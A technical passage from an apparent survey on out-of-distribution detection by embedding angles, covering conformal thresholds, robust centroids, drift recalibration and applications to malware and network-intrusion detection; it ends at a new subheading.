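The guarantee assumes that the calibration inputs and the new ID input are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one source meet this condition, but a change in the source after calibration breaks it. The operator must also choose the layer, the score and its settings without looking at the calibration set. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) gives an example that uses one ID subset to train the scoring rule and another to supply the calibration scores.

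The guarantee doesn't require round clusters or any particular distribution of angles. It doesn't measure how well the detector works. At a 5% false-alarm rate, random scores satisfy the guarantee but catch only 5% of OOD inputs. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) notes that controlling false alarms often reduces the power to detect OOD inputs.

Leaving out the correction weakens the guarantee, though less so as the calibration set grows. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which detects robot failures, uses the uncorrected percentile of held-out normal episodes, so it describes its error rate as approximate.

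### How far one calibration set can mislead

The conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. The operator has only one, and its angles may happen to be unusually small. Bates and colleagues use a known result for the false-alarm rate that a particular calibration set produces. If the scores have no ties, this rate follows a beta distribution:

$$\text{false-alarm rate} \sim \text{Beta}(\ell,\ n + 1 - \ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

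The brackets mean rounding down. At a 5% target, the false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points for sets of 100 examples and 0.7 for sets of 1,000. About one set in eleven produces a false-alarm rate above 8% with 100 examples, but almost none do with 1,000.

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol checked the formula on images of house numbers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024). They made 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 images, used each to set a 10% threshold, and measured the false-alarm rate on the remaining images, which numbered more than 520,000. The 53 rates closely matched the predicted distribution.

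Lower targets need more data, because the relative error is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$. Bates and colleagues note that with 1,600 examples, a detector with a 10% target is very unlikely to exceed 12%, but one with a 1% target can quite easily exceed 1.5%.

An operator who wants more certainty can use a higher threshold. Reehorst and Schniter search for the lowest threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate within the target with a chosen probability. The table applies their rule with a 5% target and a 90% probability.

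| Calibration examples | Ordinary conformal rank | Rank for 90% confidence | Average false-alarm rate at the higher rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96th | 99th | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 951st | 960th | 4.1% |
| 10,000 | 9,501st | 9,529th | 4.7% |

If the threshold is set from 100 examples, the detector has to aim for 2% false alarms to be reasonably sure of staying below 5%, so it misses more OOD inputs.

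Sampling error also affects benchmark results. Novello and colleagues recalculated AUROC with a correction that gives 99% confidence that false-alarm rates along the curve aren't underestimated. Across 18 scores on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, this usually lowered AUROC by one to two points. On near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10, the AUROC of nearest-neighbour distance fell from 90.7% to 89.7%. The correction lowered most scores' AUROC by similar amounts, so it rarely changes which score is best, but they note that new methods are often reported as the best by a fraction of a point.

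### One threshold or one per class

A single threshold for all classes controls the overall false-alarm rate, but the rate for each class depends on how widely that class spreads. In the earlier von Mises-Fisher example, cats have a concentration of 50 and trucks have a concentration of 5. If the two classes are equally common, a shared threshold of 57 degrees from each image's own class centroid accepts 95% of the images, but flags 10% of trucks and almost no cats.

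Separate thresholds give each class a 5% false-alarm rate. The detector then accepts an input within 20 degrees of the cat centroid or 66 degrees of the truck centroid.

Shared and separate thresholds miss different OOD inputs. A shared threshold accepts a fox 45 degrees from "cat" and 80 from "truck", but separate thresholds flag it because the limit for cats is tighter. The shared threshold flags a tractor 62 degrees from "truck" and 75 from "cat", but separate thresholds accept it because the limit for trucks is looser. Separate thresholds therefore detect more OOD inputs near tight classes but miss more near loose ones.

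Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that a shared threshold usually had a slightly better AUROC than separate ones, and they suggest that the clusters overlap enough for it to work. Overall AUROC doesn't measure how false alarms are distributed among classes, so an operator who must keep them from falling mainly on one class may still prefer separate thresholds.

Separate thresholds also need much more calibration data. If 1,000 examples cover 100 classes evenly, each class has ten, which is too few to set a conformal threshold at 5%. With the minimum of 19 per class, the false-alarm rate for a class averages 5%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points.

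### The median-absolute-deviation rule

A percentile threshold flags about 5% of the data that set it, even if those data contain nothing unusual. Another rule flags only angles that stand far above the typical angle. It uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the angles from their own median:

$$\text{MAD} = \text{median}_i\, |\theta_i - \tilde\theta|, \qquad \text{flag if } \theta > \tilde\theta + k \cdot \text{MAD}$$

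Here $\tilde\theta$ is the median angle and $k$ is a number the operator chooses. Suppose the angles in a class are 10, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17, 19 and 70 degrees. The median is 15 and the MAD is 2, so with $k = 4$ the threshold is 23 degrees and the rule flags the example at 70. A threshold of three standard deviations above the mean would miss it, because the outlier raises the mean to 21 degrees and the standard deviation to 18, which puts that threshold at about 74.

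The malware detector CADE uses the MAD rule because it adapts to the spread of each class, but the rule's false-alarm rate depends on the shape of the distribution of angles. With $k = 4$, the rule flags about 0.35% of angles that follow a normal distribution. In a tight von Mises-Fisher class in three dimensions, it flags about 1.2%, because the angles have a longer upper tail. An operator who needs a particular rate can still measure the rule's rate on a calibration set.

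### When the training data contain outliers

So far, every example used to build the detector has been a genuine class member. Real datasets contain wrong labels and damaged images, which affect both the centroid and the threshold. Suppose the embeddings of 90 cat images all point at 0 degrees, and those of 10 trucks wrongly labelled "cat" point at 90 degrees. Their average is (0.9, 0.1), so the centroid moves about 6 degrees towards the trucks.

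The damage to the threshold is far worse. The trucks now lie 84 degrees from the centroid and make up more than 5% of the class. If the calibration set contains the same share of wrong labels, the 95th-percentile threshold is also 84 degrees, and the detector accepts almost anything. The harm is smaller if only 2% of calibration examples are extreme outliers. The false-alarm rate on genuine ID inputs then falls from 5% to about 3%, and the detector misses more OOD inputs.

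Shah, Van Tricht and colleagues (2026), in *Embeddings based Anomaly Detection for Cleaning Global Crop Type Reference Datasets*, faced this problem with several million labelled points on farmland and other land. They compare each point's embedding with others that have the same label in the same area. To stop outliers from pulling the centroid towards themselves, they use a trimmed centroid:

1. Average all the embeddings in the group.
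2. Measure the cosine distance of each embedding from this average.
3. Set aside the farthest share $\tau$, which must be at least as large as the expected share of outliers.
4. Average the rest, then measure all the distances again.
5. Repeat until the average stops changing.

In the cat example, trimming 10% removes all the trucks, and the centroid returns to 0 degrees. But the operator should not take the threshold from the trimmed data, because if the data were clean, a threshold at the 95th percentile of the closest 90% would accept only 85.5% of the class and falsely flag the other 14.5%.

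Shah and colleagues flag points using the MAD rule with $k = 4$, up to a maximum of 10% of any group. Their score combines the distance to the trimmed centroid with the distance to nearby embeddings. They tested it by deliberately changing some labels. AUROC ranged from 66% to 84% across five regions when they replaced labels with random other crops, and from 66% to 76% when they used crops from the same area, which are easier to confuse. They didn't test the trimmed centroid separately, so these results don't show how much trimming contributed.

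Trimming fails when outliers dominate a group. When Shah and colleagues also corrupted every label from a single source, AUROC fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The wrong examples then formed a consistent cluster and could determine the centroid.

Removing too many points also does harm. Dropping only the most extreme points, or giving suspicious ones less weight, generally improved the crop classifier, while dropping every flagged point gave the worst results on average. Many flagged points were probably unusual but correctly labelled, and a detector trained without them is more likely to raise false alarms on similar inputs.

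In *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) keep extreme training examples but limit their influence. For each coordinate of the embedding, they set a limit at a chosen percentile of the distances from the mean and move any value beyond it back to that limit. In experiments with ImageNet, this lowered the FPR95 of nearest-neighbour distance by 5.65 points on a set of plant photographs. An outlier can still shift a centroid, but only by a limited amount.

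### How many flags are correct

If OOD inputs are rare, most of a detector's flags can be wrong even when its error rates are low. Suppose one input in 1,000 is OOD, and the detector flags 95% of OOD inputs and 5% of ID inputs. Among 100,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 OOD inputs and 4,995 of the 99,900 ID inputs. Only 95 of the 5,090 flags, or 1.9%, are correct.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of OOD inputs and $d$ the share of them that the detector catches, the share of correct flags is

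$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1 - \pi)\alpha}$$

Catching every OOD input would raise the share of correct flags only from 1.9% to 2.0%. Reducing false alarms helps far more, but the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the flags to be correct at the same detection rate. A conformal threshold that strict needs more than 1,000 calibration examples and will usually miss more OOD inputs than the original threshold.

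An operator who can review inputs in batches can directly control the expected share of flags that are false alarms. Bates and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of $m$ inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest $j$ for which the $j$-th p-value is at most $jq/m$, and flags the first $j$ inputs. The expected share of false alarms is then at most $q$, counting the share as zero when there are no flags. All the p-values depend on the same calibration set, which could have invalidated the procedure, but Bates and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets.

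This control requires a large calibration set when OOD inputs are rare. To flag a single input in a batch of 1,000 with $q = 10\%$, the procedure needs a p-value of at most 0.0001. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so the calibration set must contain at least 9,999 examples.

### Why FPR95 differs from deployed performance

Benchmark figures usually come from thresholds that an operator could not have set in advance. To compute FPR95, researchers usually fit the threshold to the ID test images so that it accepts exactly 95% of them. An operator has to set the threshold before new inputs arrive, so it may accept 93% or 97% of the new ID inputs instead. Reehorst and Schniter also fit the thresholds for their detection rates to the test set, even though their paper gives a method for setting one on separate data.

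The reversed meaning of FPR95 is further from practice because its threshold catches 95% of a particular OOD set, and so changes with each set. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that a deployed detector needs a single threshold for all kinds of OOD input. They recommend setting it on ID data or on a separate OOD validation set, then keeping it fixed for all tests.

With a threshold chosen using CIFAR-100 as the validation set, ODIN missed 17.0% of house-number digits, compared with 50.9% at the 5% threshold, but it flagged 19.6% of ID images. The OOD set used to choose a threshold can therefore greatly change the balance between false alarms and misses.

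Adding more images from the same OOD set doesn't solve this problem. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) measured FPR95 on repeated random samples of 655 images from each of several OOD sets. Sampling error had a standard deviation of only 1.4 to 1.8 points, while results for different OOD sets were 12.7 to 16.4 points apart.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors that monitor a system as it runs, and finds that some are slow to cross their calibrated threshold even though they separate normal from abnormal scores well. AUROC and FPR95 don't include this delay, so an operator of such a system has to measure it at the deployed threshold.

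## Whether distance from the training data is the right thing to measure

A large angle to every class centroid shows that an embedding is unusual, but an operator usually wants to know, for example, whether the input's class is new or the predicted label is wrong. A blurred photograph of a cat may lie 35 degrees from the "cat" centroid and still get the right label. A fox may lie 12 degrees from "cat", and a cat that the network mistakes for a dog may lie 10 degrees from "dog". A threshold of 30 degrees flags only the blurred cat, the one input of the three that the classifier handles correctly. Any threshold low enough to flag the fox also flags the blurred cat.

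### The wrong-questions argument

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such errors follow from how classifiers learn. A feature-based score measures whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, but training does not ensure that this distance reflects whether the input came from another distribution. A network trained only to separate cars from trucks need not learn what separates either of them from dogs, so its embedding may lack the information needed to tell a dog from a truck, even though the two are easy to tell apart.

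To show this, they trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, which it classified with 95% accuracy. They then gave it images of dogs, whose embeddings overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

Researchers used ImageNet-1K to estimate how well any score could separate ID from OOD images. For each of four classifiers, they trained a linear "oracle" on the embeddings of both kinds of image, then tested it on new ones. A real detector has no OOD images to learn from, so they treated the oracle's remaining error as irreducible. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate ID images from those in ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet-1K.

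An embedding can also contain the information needed to distinguish ID from OOD images in a form that a distance doesn't capture. Li and colleagues reduced the embeddings to between 32 and 256 principal components, computed from ID and OOD images together, and kept the number that worked best. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average.

A difference in a few directions can be hard to detect with a distance that sums over many. Suppose a class follows a Gaussian in 512 dimensions. The squared Mahalanobis distance of its members averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. A new class that differs only by a displacement of 4 standard deviations in one direction averages 528. The two distributions of distances overlap heavily, so the AUROC is about 64%. A score based on that one direction would reach 99.8%, but that direction isn't known in advance.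 In Li and colleagues' tests, the best 32 components for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals.

They criticize softmax confidence on similar grounds. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks. Replacing the angle with the classifier's own uncertainty therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

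### Distance as a hedge

Much of this argument applies to any detector built without examples of what it should detect. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input $x$ is OOD rises with the ratio

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})}$$

ID data can supply only the denominator of the ratio of OOD density to ID density. Li and colleagues illustrate this with ID data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Ranking inputs by the true ID density is the same as ranking them by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Ranking them by $x$, with larger values treated as more likely to be OOD, gives 92.1%, so a perfect model of the ID data is not the best detector in this example.

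The best reply uses the same example. If the OOD data have mean −2 instead, the rule that did better before has an AUROC of 7.9%, while distance from 0 still has 85.5%. For each kind of OOD input, distance performs somewhat worse than a rule suited to that kind, but it works for both. An operator who can't predict what will arrive therefore has good reason to use distance, provided that the encoder represents the relevant differences at all.

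The oracle is also not an upper limit, because it draws only linear boundaries. If OOD embeddings surrounded an ID cluster on all sides, a linear boundary would do no better than guessing, while distance to the centroid could separate them perfectly. Even so, the best of the detectors that Li and colleagues tested always did worse than the oracle. They tested two versions of the Mahalanobis distance but not the cosine to class centroids. Some of the loss they attribute to irrelevant directions may come from varying embedding lengths, which Müller and Hein found to worsen detection with the Mahalanobis distance.

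Broader training can give the encoder features that its final classification task doesn't need. On ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues found that DINOv2 with a linear classifier on top did better than an ordinary supervised network of the same architecture in every OOD comparison. Li and colleagues agree that broad pretraining helps, but the largest DINOv2 model they tested still had an oracle error above 5% on ImageNet-OOD. Some pretrained models improved sharply because their training data already contained the supposedly unseen classes, which may be useful to an operator but is weak evidence that the models can recognize novelty.

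### From textures to close relatives

If the critics are right, the centroid-angle score should be worse at detecting new classes that share more features with known ones. Wang and Xiao report CTM's results separately for each OOD dataset, using an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet-1K. SSB-hard contains 49,000 images in 980 categories from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with many categories closely related to the ImageNet-1K classes. The last column gives the share of ID images that CTM must reject to catch 95% of the OOD images.

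| OOD dataset | Softmax AUROC | CTM AUROC | ID images rejected by CTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 82.4% | 97.8% | 12.7% |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 88.4% | 95.8% | 19.3% |
| OpenImage-O (general photographs) | 84.9% | 92.0% | 33.0% |
| NINCO | 80.0% | 82.9% | 55.7% |
| SSB-hard | 72.1% | 68.5% | 80.1% |

CTM's AUROC is 29 points lower on SSB-hard than on Textures, and CTM beats softmax on Textures but does worse than softmax on SSB-hard. The earlier near-OOD average didn't show this because it combined a gain on NINCO with a loss on SSB-hard. The gap on SSB-hard was larger with DenseNet-121, where CTM scored 65.0% and softmax scored 71.1%.

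The likely cause is that, as described earlier, training discards the features that separate cats from foxes because no label depends on them. Close relatives of the known classes therefore stay near them, while a picture of woven cloth stays far away because it shares few features with any class.

The CIFAR results only partly fit this explanation. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, CTM had an AUROC of 77.3%, slightly below softmax at 78.5%. CIFAR-100 includes leopards and pickup trucks, which resemble the cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. With the datasets swapped, CTM beat softmax by 88.7% to 87.2%. New classes that resemble known ones are therefore harder to detect by angle, but CTM does not always do worse on them than softmax.

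CTM's strong result on Textures may also overstate its ability to recognize new classes. *COOkeD*, a 2025 paper on combining detectors, notes that far-OOD datasets usually differ from the training data in visual style as well as in class, which makes them easier to detect. A detector that responds to style therefore does better on far-OOD benchmarks, but it also produces false alarms when a known class appears in a new style.

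### Known classes in new conditions

Full-spectrum benchmarks count shifted images of known classes as in-distribution (ID), so a detector scores worse if it rates them as out-of-distribution. On ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues added about 50,000 such images to 45,000 ordinary ones. They report AUROC instead of the share of images flagged at a fixed threshold. Because AUROC averages over ID inputs, we can calculate the AUROC for the shifted images alone from the standard and full-spectrum figures.

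| Method, near-OOD | Standard | Full-spectrum | Shifted images alone (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 76.0% | 60.8% | 47% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 50% |
| MOS | 72.9% | 66.2% | 60% |

A detector with an AUROC near 50% can barely tell a shifted image of a known class from an ordinary image of a similar new class. Unless the two score distributions have very different shapes, a threshold that catches half of the new-class images also flags about half of the shifted ones. MOS, which arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy, lost the least performance of the methods tested. SHE is the closest of the three to the centroid-angle score, but it also depends on embedding length, so its result is only indirect evidence about the angle.

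Newer tests show the same difficulty. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used only shifted images as ID data and ordinary ImageNet photographs as OOD data. The 14 existing detectors it tested had AUROCs between 49.8% and 69.0%. The paper's own method, which checks whether the parts of an object fit together, reached 79.6%, but it processes only about one image per second, compared with 89 for a simple baseline. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that its new score did about as well as similar ones in full-spectrum tests on ImageNet, but worse than ASH, an older method.

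Zhang and colleagues count flags on shifted images as errors, partly because a system that abstains on these images gets no benefit from a classifier that can label them correctly. But their classifier often mislabeled them. Its accuracy was 76.2% on ordinary images and 54.4% on the full mixture, which implies about 35% on the shifted images. An operator who wants warnings of wrong labels would therefore want roughly two-thirds of the shifted images flagged. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also treats covariate shift as something to detect, because it can make a network's output unreliable.

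Training a network to react to unfamiliar inputs can make it a worse classifier. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain about a collection of outlier images, it detected most kinds of new class better, but its accuracy on known classes under covariate shift fell by more than 10%. A single flag can't work well for both new classes and shifted images of known ones. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes identifying the kind of shift instead. An operator could then send a foggy image to the classifier with a warning and an image of a new class to a person.

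### Backgrounds and other spurious features

A class centroid includes whatever the class's training images have in common, even if it is part of the background. Suppose cows nearly always appear on grass, and the "cow" centroid is (0.8, 0.6), where the first coordinate measures cow features and the second measures grass. A cow on a beach has the embedding (0.8, 0) and lies 37 degrees from the centroid. A horse on grass, which shares some of the cow's body features, has the embedding (0.5, 0.6) and lies 13 degrees from it. If the detector's threshold is between those two angles, it flags the cow as out-of-distribution and accepts the horse.

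Zhang and colleagues suggest that such spurious features partly explain why data augmentation helps. Augmentation alters training images without changing their labels, and a network trained on many altered forms of each object should rely less on spurious features. An augmentation method called AugMix raised the near-OOD AUROC of ASH on ImageNet-1K from 78.2% to 82.2%. In the full-spectrum setting, the AUROC of SHE rose from 61.2% to 69.7% on near-OOD inputs but stayed at about 83% on far-OOD inputs.

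AugMix distorts the colours and shapes in a picture but leaves the cow in its field, so these gains don't show how much detectors rely on backgrounds. They are better evidence about texture and other low-level cues. Wang and Xiao mention SPROD, a 2025 method that tries to suppress spurious features in the class prototypes. An operator can test directly for reliance on backgrounds by comparing the angles of known objects on usual and unusual backgrounds, and by checking the angles of backgrounds without objects.

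### How a small shift raises false alarms

A few degrees can matter a great deal at a fixed threshold. Suppose the angles of ID inputs to their nearest centroid follow a normal distribution with mean 20 degrees and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the operator sets the threshold at the 95th percentile. If new conditions increase every angle by $\delta$ degrees, the false-alarm rate becomes

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(1.645 - \frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

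where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Increase in every angle | False alarms, σ = 6° | False alarms, σ = 3° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2° | 9.5% | 16.4% |
| 5° | 20.8% | 50.9% |
| 10° | 50.9% | 95.4% |

The conformal guarantee no longer applies after such a shift. The table also shows that when angles are tightly distributed, the threshold is close to the typical angle, so even a small shift can cause false alarms. Contrastive training therefore makes false alarms more frequent unless it reduces the shift as much as it reduces the spread.

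This failure can leave AUROC unchanged. If a camera fault adds 5 degrees to the angles of both ID and OOD inputs, their order stays the same, so AUROC does too, but false alarms rise from 5% to 21%.

Severe corruption can also reverse how distance scores rank ID and OOD images. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied 15 kinds of corruption, at the highest of five severities, to both ID and OOD images. On ImageNet, the average AUROC of nearest-neighbour distance fell from 75.9% to 37.8%, and that of Mahalanobis distance fell from 80.6% to 26.3%. The AUROC of softmax fell only from 86.9% to 72.8%. Values below 50% mean that corrupted OOD images usually scored as more normal than corrupted ID images.

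Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to training statistics that no longer match the data. That mismatch explains a loss of accuracy, but not why the ranking reversed. The collapse was less severe elsewhere. Mahalanobis++ reached 62.0% on the corrupted ImageNet images, and nearest-neighbour distance reached 65.4% on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, with a network trained using AugMix. Lee and colleagues didn't test the centroid-angle score.

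### Recalibrating under gradual drift

When conditions change slowly, an operator can recalculate the threshold from recent inputs. But these inputs have no labels, and both obvious ways of choosing which ones to use fail.

If the operator resets the threshold using all recent inputs, the detector flags about 5% of them whatever they contain. Suppose 10% of the stream is OOD and every OOD input has a larger angle than every ID input. The new threshold then accepts half of the OOD inputs, although the old one could have caught them all. The number of flags also doesn't rise when new classes increase, so the operator gets no warning.

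If the operator recalibrates using only accepted inputs, the threshold becomes stricter each time. A threshold set at the 95th percentile of the accepted 95% accepts only 90.25% of the original ID distribution. Without any real drift, the detector accepts a share of $0.95^n$ after $n$ rounds. After ten rounds, it accepts about 60% of ordinary inputs and flags the other 40%.

A sounder procedure is to have people label a random sample of recent inputs, including flagged ones, and to recalibrate on those that belong to known classes. This restores the false-alarm rate but not the separation between known and new classes. For example, if ID angles average 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 6, the original threshold is 29.9 degrees, and the detector misses about 10% of new-class inputs whose angles average 40 degrees with a standard deviation of 8. If only the ID angles then grow by 5 degrees,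 recalibration raises the threshold to 34.9 degrees, and the detector misses 26%.

Updating the centroids can recover some of that separation. For each accepted input with unit embedding $z$, the detector moves the class centroid slightly towards it and rescales the result to length one:

$$\mu_c \leftarrow \frac{\alpha \mu_c + (1-\alpha) z}{\|\alpha \mu_c + (1-\alpha) z\|}$$

With $\alpha = 0.99$, each new input contributes 1% to the average before rescaling, so inputs the detector wrongly accepts also move the centroid. Suppose the "cat" centroid starts at 0 degrees, the threshold is 30 degrees, and the inputs accepted as "cat" are half cats at 0 degrees and half foxes at 28 degrees. The centroid drifts to about 14 degrees. A fox at 40 degrees, previously flagged, is now only 26 degrees from the centroid and passes, while a cat at −20 degrees, previously accepted, is now 34 degrees away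 and gets flagged. Each newly accepted fox can pull the centroid further.

#### Tracking both groups

Lee and colleagues propose a method called DART that follows ID and OOD inputs together. It keeps one prototype for all ID inputs and one for all OOD inputs at each of several layers, and needs no training data during use. It processes inputs in batches:

1. In the first batch, split the inputs into provisional ID and OOD groups by softmax confidence, and average each group to get the prototypes.
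2. In each later batch, score every input by its distance to the OOD prototype divided by the sum of its distances to both prototypes. A high score means that it lies closer to the ID prototype.
3. Choose the threshold that best separates the batch's scores into two groups.
4. Drop inputs that lie unusually far from their assigned prototype, then move each prototype slightly towards the average of its remaining group.
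5. Average the scores across layers to make the final decision.

On the corrupted ImageNet data, DART had an average AUROC of 89.1%, compared with 80.0% for the next-best method. On clean images, it reached 96.1%. But wrong provisional labels can swap the ID and OOD prototypes, after which every update reinforces the mistake. DART therefore periodically compares both prototypes with the average of the inputs that softmax classifies as ID. It swaps them if the ID prototype is more than twice as far from that average as the OOD prototype and also has a lower cosine similarity to it. Without this check, performance collapsed under some corruptions. The check assumes that softmax confidence is still higher for ID inputs than for OOD inputs on average.

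OODD, an earlier method, updates its record of OOD inputs but keeps its record of ID inputs fixed. Foxes mistakenly accepted as cats therefore can't shift its definition of a cat, but it also can't adapt when images of cats change. Its AUROC was 73.7% on corrupted ImageNet images, well below DART's, but 83.6% on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, compared with 77.7% for DART.

DART's main tests were favourable to it because half of every batch was OOD and all the OOD images in a stream came from one dataset, so they tended to form a recognizable group. When Lee and colleagues mixed five OOD datasets, AUROC fell to 68.1%. They report that tracking remained reliable with only 1% OOD inputs if the prototypes had stabilized first. A stream that begins with no OOD inputs is harder, because DART's first step still splits the batch in two and labels the least confident known inputs as OOD.

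## Use against malware, network intrusion and jailbreaks

Attackers keep producing malware, network attacks and harmful prompts that no training set contains. In *CADE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021) describe a classifier trained on benign software and two malware families, A and B. If it is given a program from a new family, C, every label it can assign is wrong. A detector that measures distance from known data needs no examples of family C. Han, Wang and colleagues likewise say that detectors trained only on normal behaviour remain valid however abnormal behaviour changes.

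Such detectors can still raise false alarms when normal behaviour changes. If an office installs new backup software, its network traffic may look as unfamiliar as an attack. An operator who uses distance to detect attacks therefore assumes that most unfamiliar inputs are harmful and that few harmful inputs resemble normal ones.

### CADE and new malware families

CADE is designed to detect previously unseen families in malware and network-intrusion data. Its encoder is half of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a short vector and then rebuilds the input from it. According to *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024), CADE is trained with a contrastive loss, which enforces a set margin between members of different classes, and a reconstruction loss, which penalizes differences between the input and its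 rebuilt version.

The reconstruction loss may help with the earlier problem, in which training discards the features that separate foxes from cats. An autoencoder rebuilds its inputs less accurately when it discards a feature, so it is more likely to keep the features that distinguish a new family.

CADE scores a new program in four steps, which Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, also describe:

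1. Average the training embeddings of each class to get its centroid.
2. Measure the Euclidean distance from the new embedding to every centroid.
3. Compare each distance with the median distance for that class, and scale the difference to the class, using the median-absolute-deviation (MAD) rule described earlier.
4. Keep the smallest of these scores, and flag the program if even that one is too high.

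Suppose a program lies 6 units from the centroid of family A, whose members typically lie 2 units away with a MAD of 0.5. It lies 9 units from the centroid of family B, whose members typically lie 5 units away with a MAD of 2. Its scores, the number of MADs by which it exceeds each family's typical distance, are 8 for A and 2 for B. The program fits B much better even though it is closer to A's centroid, and a detector with a limit of 4 accepts it because its score for B is below that limit.

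Yang, Guo and colleagues reported that CADE detects drifting samples effectively, but a later comparison in *Addressing malware family concept drift with triplet autoencoder* (2025) was less favourable. The comparison left out one Android malware family at a time and tested whether detectors could recognize the held-out family as new. The paper's own method trains an autoencoder on triplets (an example, another from the same family and one from a different family) and detects new families with either a MAD rule or DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm.

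The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of new-family programs caught. A detector that flags everything can have a high F1 if most test programs are new, so the second column gives the F1 of such a detector, calculated from the sample sizes.

| Family left out | Flag everything (calculated) | CADE | Triplets, MAD | Triplets, DBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
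| FakeInstaller | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DroidKungFu | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| BaseBridge | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| FakeDoc | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Average of eight families | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

On average, CADE was only 0.09 better than flagging every program. CADE also uses a MAD rule, so it probably did worse than the first triplet version mostly because of the embedding. The gap may differ in size elsewhere, because the test sets are small and the paper's aim was to improve on CADE.

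*Combating Concept Drift* criticizes CADE for working independently of the classifier it protects. CADE can flag an unusual program that the classifier labels correctly and accept a familiar-looking one that the classifier mislabels. A later detector, HCC, replaces the autoencoder's decoder with a small classifier, so its embedding also reflects the classification task. In the daily workflow that *SEED* (2026) describes, such detectors pick out uncertain samples, an analyst labels them, and the operator adds them to the training set. A false alarm takes some of the analyst's time but still yields a labelled example.

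### CLAD and the direction of benign traffic

A network intrusion detector can use a single centroid for benign traffic and treat everything far from it as an attack. *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called CLAD. CLAD trains on known attacks as well as benign traffic, but scores inputs only by their angle to the benign centroid.

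CLAD rescales every embedding to length one. For two embeddings $z_i$ and $z_j$, it uses the distance $d_{ij} = (1 - z_i \cdot z_j)/2$, which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|B_0|} \sum_{i \in B_0} \left[ \frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} d_{ip}^2 + \frac{1}{|N(i)|} \sum_{n \in N(i)} (1 - d_{in})^2 \right]$$

Here $B_0$ is the set of benign flows (records of network connections) in a batch, and only these flows serve as anchors. For each anchor $i$, $P(i)$ contains the other benign flows and $N(i)$ contains the known attacks. The first term is lowest when all benign flows point in the same direction, and the second is lowest when all known attacks point in the opposite direction. Wilkie and colleagues derive the loss from a von Mises-Fisher model of benign traffic, so a flow's cosine similarity to the benign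 centroid is the natural score.

CLAD was tested on Lycos2017, a collection of about 1.8 million network flows, with two attack classes left out of training: Heartbleed, which exploits a flaw in encryption software, and SQL injection, which targets a website's database. The last column gives the share of benign flows that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of an attack class, averaged over the two classes.

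| Detector | Training data | AUROC, Heartbleed | AUROC, SQL injection | Benign flows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAD | Benign and known attacks | 99.6% | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| DUAD | Benign only | 98.7% | 88.4% | 11.9% |
| DAE-LR | Benign only | 99.98% | 77.8% | 17.2% |
| Siamese network | Benign and known attacks | 69.2% | 99.7% | 16.6% |
| Ordinary classifier | Benign and known attacks | 7.2% | 99.6% | 50.0% |

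The ordinary classifier recognized SQL injection, probably because its training data included two other kinds of web attack, but it ranked Heartbleed as more normal than most benign traffic. Detectors trained only on benign data did well on Heartbleed but poorly on SQL injection. CLAD did well on both, although two classes from one dataset are a narrow test of unseen attacks. Its false-alarm rate of about 0.5% would produce about 5,300 false alarms per million benign flows.

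#### Where unseen attacks land

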